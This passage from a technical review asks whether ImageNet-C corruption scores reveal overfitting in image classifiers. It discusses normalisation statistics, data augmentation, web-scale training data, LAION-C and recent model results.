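In Rohlfs's figures, GoogLeNet has a generalisation gap of 7.3 points and loses 11.9 points on the new photographs. Wide ResNet 101-2 has a gap of 17.5 points and loses 12.3, so its gap is about ten points larger but its loss is less than half a point larger.

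Networks with equal clean accuracy show a faint sign of an effect. MobileNet v3 large has a gap of 18.8 points and scores 60.5% on the new photographs, while VGG-19 with batch normalisation has a gap of 10.5 points and scores 61.9%. The more overfitted network scores only 1.4 points lower, and with 10,000 photographs the margin of error for each score is about one point.

### Corrupted images as a stand-in for other shifts

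The largest comparison across datasets comes from Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. Starting from nine network designs pretrained on ImageNet, they fine-tuned (trained further on new tasks) more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of datasets. In each pair, one dataset came from the same source as the fine-tuning images and the other showed the same classes in a different setting, such as sketches instead of photographs. They also applied 17 types of corruption to the test images from the first source.

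To see whether corrupted images added anything to clean ones, they proceeded as follows:

1. For each pair, fit a straight line that predicts accuracy in the different setting from clean accuracy.
2. Calculate how far each network lies above or below the line.
3. Test whether error on corrupted images predicts these distances.

Error on corrupted images correlated strongly with error in a different setting, but it added little information beyond clean error. Real images from another setting were much more informative. In a separate statistical analysis, a single underlying factor was enough to describe clean error, error on corrupted images and error under adversarial attack, but performance in the different settings needed a separate factor.

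Wenzel and colleagues show that corrupted and clean accuracy contain largely the same information across a wide range of tasks. They did not examine generalisation gaps, so their study is only indirect evidence about overfitting.

They also found that the line is less universal than earlier work suggested. For some pairs of datasets, accuracy in the new setting rose with clean accuracy. For others, networks with nearly the same clean accuracy differed widely in the new setting, all networks did badly there, or there was no clear pattern. They never saw accuracy in the new setting fall as clean accuracy rose.

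### When better clean accuracy goes with worse results elsewhere

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and Abbasnejad (2022) found cases where performance on shifted test images falls as performance on unshifted ones rises. They found them in Camelyon17, which Wenzel and colleagues had also used. It is a collection of tissue images for detecting tumours, with training images from some hospitals and shifted test images from another.

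Teney and colleagues took ten DenseNet-121 networks that differed only in their random starting points, retrained the last layer of each, and measured accuracy after each of 10 epochs. In nearly all cases, accuracy on the original hospitals and accuracy on the new hospital moved in opposite directions. The pattern became much clearer when they trained 24 copies of the last layer at a time and pushed each to use different features.

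Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of how those studies selected networks. When they plotted only the networks from the tenth epoch, with all ten starting points on one graph, the falling lines disappeared. The graph instead showed a vertical band of networks with similar clean accuracy but very different accuracy on images from the new hospital.

Such a trade-off can arise when a feature helps on one source of images and misleads on another. Suppose cows appear on grass in the training images and on sand in the shifted ones, and camels the reverse. A network that uses the background will gain accuracy on the first set and lose it on the second. Teney and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the original data, but it isn't overfitting in the sense of a large generalisation gap, because the background is just as useful on held-out images from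 the same source. Training accuracy and clean test accuracy can therefore both rise.

Corruptions are less likely to create this kind of conflict, because they do not swap the backgrounds of two classes. But Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data can also make the correlation negative when combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label. For linear classifiers, they also prove a minimum level of error on shifted data under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features. Networks trained on wrong labels might therefore not follow the line that holds for ordinary networks.

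### Is there a better predictor than clean accuracy?

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for other properties of a network that might explain its accuracy on shifted images. Their new measures use the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Most of what people recognise in a picture depends on the phases, which determine where edges lie.

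One of the measures works like this:

1. Pick two test images at random.
2. Keep the phases of the first image and change its amplitudes gradually, in 100 steps, towards those of the second.
3. Record the step at which the network's prediction first changes.
4. Average over thousands of pairs.

A high average means that a network keeps its prediction while the picture stays recognisable to a person. The table gives R² values for predicting accuracy on each test from this measure and two others, across the 33 ImageNet networks. The last column is for the Jacobian norm, Novak and colleagues' measure of sensitivity to tiny changes.

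| Test | Clean accuracy | Amplitude measure | Sensitivity to tiny changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Contrast | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Defocus blur | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The amplitude measure explained robustness clearly better than clean accuracy did for noise and contrast, but much worse for new photographs. For conventionally pruned CIFAR-10 networks, it explained little of the robustness to Gaussian noise (R² = 0.12), and clean accuracy explained hardly more (R² = 0.16). Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that no known measure consistently explains robustness best.

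The sensitivity result bears more directly on overfitting. Sensitivity was closely linked to the generalisation gap in Novak and colleagues' fully connected networks, but it had almost no relation to corruption accuracy in these ImageNet classifiers. However, the two sets of networks are too different for a close comparison.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives more recent correlations for a large collection of image classifiers:

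| | Clean accuracy | Corruption robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption robustness | 0.62 | – |
| Robustness to other distribution shifts | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Number of weights | 0.31 | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0.62 is well below the 1.0 that a perfect linear relationship would give. The size of the gap depends partly on the measure, since a robustness score that already adjusts for clean accuracy will correlate less with clean accuracy than raw corruption accuracy does.

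The figure of 0.80 suggests that corruption tests can be informative. With clean accuracy held constant, the correlation between the two kinds of robustness is still about 0.79. This contrasts with the 0.24 for ImageNetV2 in the 2020 comparison and with Wenzel and colleagues' finding that corrupted images added little. Differences in training data or data augmentation could raise both kinds of robustness, so the correlation may reflect how researchers trained the networks. The comparison doesn't include training accuracy, so these correlations can't show whether the less robust networks had overfitted.

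## What besides overfitting changes a network's ImageNet-C score?

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) lowered a ResNet-50's mCE by 14.5 points without retraining it. They replaced the network's stored batch-normalisation statistics, which left its generalisation gap unchanged. Data augmentation and larger training sets can change the score even more. These influences can hide overfitting or make a well-fitted network look overfitted.

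### Normalisation statistics

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network on a standard scale. Each layer computes a number of feature maps, which are grids of values showing where in the image some feature occurs. Batch normalisation rescales every value in a map:

rescaled value = (value − μ) / σ

During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that map over the current batch of images. Afterwards, the network uses fixed values of μ and σ stored during training.

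Corruption can make the stored mean and standard deviation wrong. Suppose a feature map has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and fog changes these to 1 and 0.5. A value of 1.5 is then one standard deviation above average, so it should be normalised to +1. Normalising with the stored values gives −0.5 instead, so a strong feature reaches the later layers as a weak one.

Schneider and colleagues measured μ and σ again on the corrupted images, which requires no labels. When they had only a few images, they blended the old and new values:

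μ = N / (N + n) × (training mean) + n / (N + n) × (corrupted mean)

Here n is the number of corrupted images, and N determines how much weight the training mean keeps. With N = 16 and n = 8, the training mean keeps two thirds of the weight. The method blends the variances in the same way.

| Corrupted images used at a time | ResNet-50's mCE | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 39.2% |
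| 8 | 65.0 | 48.6% |
| All 50,000 of one type and severity | 62.2 | 50.7% |

Even a single image lowered mCE to 71.4. All 25 standard ImageNet networks in the study improved, typically by about 10 points.

Updating the statistics doesn't change the learned weights, and the network can still use its original statistics on clean images. Its training accuracy, clean accuracy and generalisation gap therefore stay the same, while its corruption drop shrinks from 36.9 to 25.4 points. An overfitted network with updated statistics could easily score better than a well-fitted one without them. Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting results with and without the update, because the benchmark normally involves classifying each image separately.

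The method works only when many images share the same kind of corruption. When the researchers mixed corruption types and severities, ResNet-50's error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

The result also complicates the argument that overfitted networks fail because corruption destroys the incidental details they depend on. This ResNet-50 lost 36.9 points of accuracy to corruption and recovered 11.5 of them with new means and standard deviations, which can't restore lost details. Almost a third of the drop therefore came from badly scaled values.

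A network's score also depends on whether it uses batch normalisation. Schneider and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which does not depend on batches, and another with Fixup, a way of setting the starting weights that makes normalisation unnecessary. Their mCEs were 72.4 and 72.0, compared with 76.7 for the ordinary ResNet-50 with batch normalisation. The Fixup network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one on clean images, so better general accuracy does not explain its lower mCE.

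Pavlitskaya and colleagues used batch normalisation as one of their techniques to discourage overfitting in an experiment with 16 networks. The statistics stored in their better-fitted networks may not have matched the corrupted images, making those networks look worse.

### Training on corrupted images

The most direct way to improve accuracy on a corruption is to train on it. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) did this in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, using ResNet-50 networks and ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair. They compared the networks with people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

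The table shows the results for two kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a random number between fixed limits to each pixel. Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white, much like impulse noise in ImageNet-C. Random guessing would give 6.25% accuracy.

| Training images | Accuracy on uniform noise | Accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise only | 80.3% | 6.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise only | 10.2% | 79.4% |
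| Eight kinds of image, without salt-and-pepper noise | 71.5% | 13.6% |
| Eight kinds of image, without uniform noise | 11.0% | 78.6% |
| (People) | 45.6% | not tested |

The networks trained on uniform noise far outperformed people on it, but performed close to chance on another kind of noise that looks similar to people. Training on eight kinds of image at once barely improved accuracy on the kind left out.

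Laugros and colleagues, however, found that training on one of ImageNet-C's three noises helped considerably with the other two. The experiments differ in several ways. In particular, Geirhos and colleagues' images with uniform noise were also grey and low in contrast. So how much training on one corruption helps with others seems to depend on the exact corruptions and the rest of the training data.

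A network trained on the same kind of noise as the test uses could score well despite overfitting. It could also score badly on a test with a different kind of noise, even if it had not overfitted.

### AugMix and DeepAugment

ImageNet-C's rules discourage training on its test corruptions, so researchers have looked for other forms of data augmentation that improve the score. Two well-known examples are AugMix and DeepAugment. AugMix applies random combinations of simple operations, such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment passes each image through a network designed to compress or enlarge pictures, but randomly alters the network's weights and internal values. The output shows the same object with strange colours and textures.

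Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, compared them on a ResNet-50:

| Training | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 |
| Both | 24.2% | 53.6 |

Using both methods together lowered mCE by 23 points and raised clean error slightly. These were leading results for a ResNet-50 in 2020, though much larger models have since done far better.

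Some of the improvement carried over to real blur. Basart and colleagues collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, and training with both methods lowered the error on them from 58.7% to 51.7%. On the benchmark's artificial blurs, the average error fell from 65% to 45%, so the gain on real blur was about a third as large.

Data augmentation can make corruption accuracy look like a better test for overfitting than it is. Augmentation usually narrows the generalisation gap and can separately improve robustness, so among networks trained with and without it, those with smaller gaps would tend to be more robust even if overfitting had no effect on robustness. Basart and colleagues did not report training accuracy, so their results can't show how much augmentation changed the gap.

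Network size could have the opposite effect. In a separate comparison, Basart and colleagues trained ResNets with 50, 152 and 500 layers, and mCE fell from 80.6 to 74.0 to 68.5 as depth increased. Pavlitskaya and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 networks had slightly wider generalisation gaps than their smaller ones. If the same is true on ImageNet, larger networks will look better on ImageNet-C despite overfitting more.

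### Augmentation that resembles the test

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that a corruption test can be unfair even when the test corruptions are left out of training. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with one basic image change each, then tested them on motion blur, which none had been trained on. Networks trained on shifted, slanted or rotated images did much better than a network trained on clean images, but those trained on colour changes did not.

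The explanation is that the researchers followed AugMix and overlaid several altered copies of an image. When the copies are slightly shifted, the result looks very much like motion blur.

To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues defined the minimal sample distance:

1. Run a set of images through a network trained with only basic augmentation, and record the features it computes just before its final layer.
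2. Alter the images and record the features again. The average difference between the two describes the alteration as a point in space.
3. Do this for many random examples of a corruption, and average the resulting points.
4. Do it for 100,000 random examples of an augmentation, and take the distance from the corruption's average point to the nearest of them.

If three examples of an augmentation lie at distances of 0.3, 1.8 and 2.4 from the corruption, the minimal sample distance is 0.3, and the two more distant examples don't affect it.

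Mintun and colleagues used the nearest example because of another experiment, in which they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise. An augmentation may therefore help even if it only rarely produces something like the test corruption.

They then trained a network with each of 512 augmentation schemes, one for every combination of nine basic changes. Augmentations that came closer to a corruption tended to give lower error on it: the rank correlation between minimal sample distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, although the distance predicted error poorly for brightness.

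A strong correlation remained when the researchers kept a trained network's weights fixed and only recomputed its batch-normalisation statistics on the augmented images. Part of augmentation's benefit may therefore come from better-suited statistics.

### A second set of corruptions

If a method improves ImageNet-C scores because it resembles the test corruptions, its advantage should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from the original set in their feature space. The ImageNet version includes sparkles, checkerboards, wave patterns and several unusual kinds of noise. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training would have about the same average error as on ImageNet-C.

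The table shows average error rates for ResNet-50s. AutoAugment uses combinations of image operations chosen to improve clean accuracy, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image.

| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
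| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 points | 6.7 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are almost tied on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian loses most of its advantage on the new set. AugMix and DeepAugment keep more than half of theirs, which suggests they also improve robustness more generally.

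The new corruptions were not harder for every robust network. Mintun and colleagues tested five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation. Three had lower error on the new set, one had almost the same error, and one had error 1.1 points higher.

Even the smaller gains depend on a few corruptions. Without the checkerboards and one kind of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have average errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. The new set has only ten corruption types, so a different selection could have changed the ranking again.

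### Web-scale training data

Leading vision models now often train on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, many of them already blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how such models handle unfamiliar damage. A good score might mean only that the training data already contained the same kinds of damage.

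They give three kinds of evidence, using LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images with captions:

- Searches of the collection for terms related to the corruptions easily turned up similar pictures.
- Models trained on web data do very well on ImageNet-C but much less well on a new set of artificial corruptions.
- According to a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, LAION-400M is closer to ImageNet-C (about 40) than to the new set (about 70).

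The new set, LAION-C, has six corruption types, each at five severities. Li and colleagues applied these corruptions to ImageNet validation images sorted into 16 broad classes and compared models with 19 people in a laboratory. The last two columns give the best accuracy on each type, averaged over severities.

| Type | What it does | Best model | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% |
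| Vertical lines | Redraws the image with short coloured lines | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | Moves parts of the image sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 98.6% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with small pieces of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% |

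The best model, a large network called EVA, averaged 67.5%. People averaged 47.0%, or 55.2% if we count only the best person on each type. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, though OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%, despite 81.2% accuracy on clean images.

The evidence that web data contain ImageNet-C's corruptions is convincing, but it doesn't show how much of the models' success comes from training on those corruptions. LAION-C is harder partly by design, because Li and colleagues raised the highest severity of each corruption type until either people or a standard model could only guess. Lower accuracy on LAION-C is therefore weak evidence that its corruptions are less familiar. The distance measure may reflect how severe the damage is as well as how rare it is on the web.

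Other results suggest that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. Across 40 models, the rank correlation between accuracy on ImageNet-C and on LAION-C was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of models were in the same order on both tests. Mintun and colleagues also tested a ResNeXt trained on a huge collection of Instagram photographs. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on their unusual corruptions. The difference would probably be larger if the network's robustness came only from familiarity with the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C.

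In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, updating the normalisation statistics lowered mCE from 66.6 to 56.7 for a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet, but only from 51.7 to 51.6 for the same design trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The statistics from the larger training set apparently already suited corrupted images. This could be because that set contained similar damage or because the network had learned more stable features.

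Large training sets also helped on other altered images. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes and several kinds of noise. Only two models had a higher average accuracy than people. One had trained on 14 million images and the other on 300 million, compared with about 1.3 million in ImageNet.

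Web-scale training can hide overfitting on ImageNet. Developers often train a model on web images and then fine-tune it on ImageNet. The model could severely overfit the ImageNet training images during fine-tuning yet keep much of the robustness it gained from the web images. A network trained only on ImageNet could have a tiny generalisation gap and still get a much worse ImageNet-C score than the fine-tuned model.

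### Current scores and the room left

Recent models have a far lower mCE than ResNet-50's 76.7. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports ImageNet-C results for the model of the same name and several competitors. The DINOv3 model is a network from Meta with about 7 billion weights that learns from images without labels. To test each model as a classifier, the researchers froze it and trained a single new layer on ImageNet.

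A network's mCE is better compared with the score it would get if corruption did no harm than with 0, which is unrealistic for any network that makes mistakes on clean images. Random guessing gives an mCE of about 129, so a network with the same error on every corruption type has an mCE of about 1.29 times that error. DINOv3's clean error is 11.6%, so its mCE would be 15.0 if corruption did no harm.

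| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score | Score if corruption did no harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.7 | 30.9 | 45.8 |
| Franca | 84.8% | 40.0 | 19.7 | 20.3 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 | 15.6 | 17.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 | 13.8 | 8.9 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 | 15.0 | 4.6 |

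By this calculation, DINOv3 could improve by less than 5 points without becoming more accurate on clean images. The calculation assumes that the scores are mCEs, but the *DINOv3* results table labels them only "lower is better". If they are plain error rates, corruption lowers DINOv3's accuracy by 8 points, still far less than the 37 points for ResNet-50. The newer models also received images 448 or 512 pixels wide instead of the usual 224, so the comparison with ResNet-50 is approximate.

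Although the best models have little room left to improve on ImageNet-C, some still get clearly different scores. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, but its ImageNet-C score is 10.4 points worse.

That difference is unlikely to reveal much about overfitting to ImageNet. DINOv3 passes 4,096 numbers to a layer that chooses among 1,000 classes, so the researchers fitted only about 4 million weights, less than 0.1% of the total, to the ImageNet labels. The robustness comes mainly from the frozen network, which was trained earlier without those labels. Siméoni and colleagues do not report training accuracy for the new layers, so the models' generalisation gaps on ImageNet are unknown.

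### Fitted to the benchmark or overfitted to the training images?

A network that does well only on the benchmark's corruptions has a different problem from one that has overfitted its training images. Li and colleagues produced a clear example of the first problem when they fine-tuned a large vision model on training images with the six LAION-C corruptions, to check that the corrupted images still contained enough information to be classified. Average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on clean images from the same 16 classes fell from 99.8% to 99.2%.

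This change was in how well the model handled six particular kinds of corruption, and it barely shows in the results on clean held-out images. The model already classified nearly all of those images correctly, so its generalisation gap on the 16 classes could hardly have exceeded a fraction of a point before or after.

Mintun and colleagues treat corruption robustness as a second learning task, with augmentations as the training set and corruptions as the test set. By that analogy, ImageNet-C has only 15 test examples, however many photographs it contains. Tuning a method on them can easily produce gains that don't carry over to other corruptions, so Mintun and colleagues recommend holding out some dissimilar corruptions for a final test.

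Two more invented networks, alongside the earlier Networks A and B, show how the two faults can combine:

| Fault | Training accuracy | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (Network B) | 80% | 76% | 40% | 40% |
| Overfitted to the training images (Network A) | 100% | 76% | 40% | 40% |
| Fitted to the benchmark | 80% | 76% | 55% | 42% |
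| Both | 100% | 76% | 55% | 42% |

Anyone who used ImageNet-C to look for overfitting would prefer the last network to the first, even though the last network's generalisation gap is 24 points and the first's is 4. Testing on new corruptions would show that most of the last network's apparent robustness is specific to the benchmark's corruptions, but would not reveal its overfitting.
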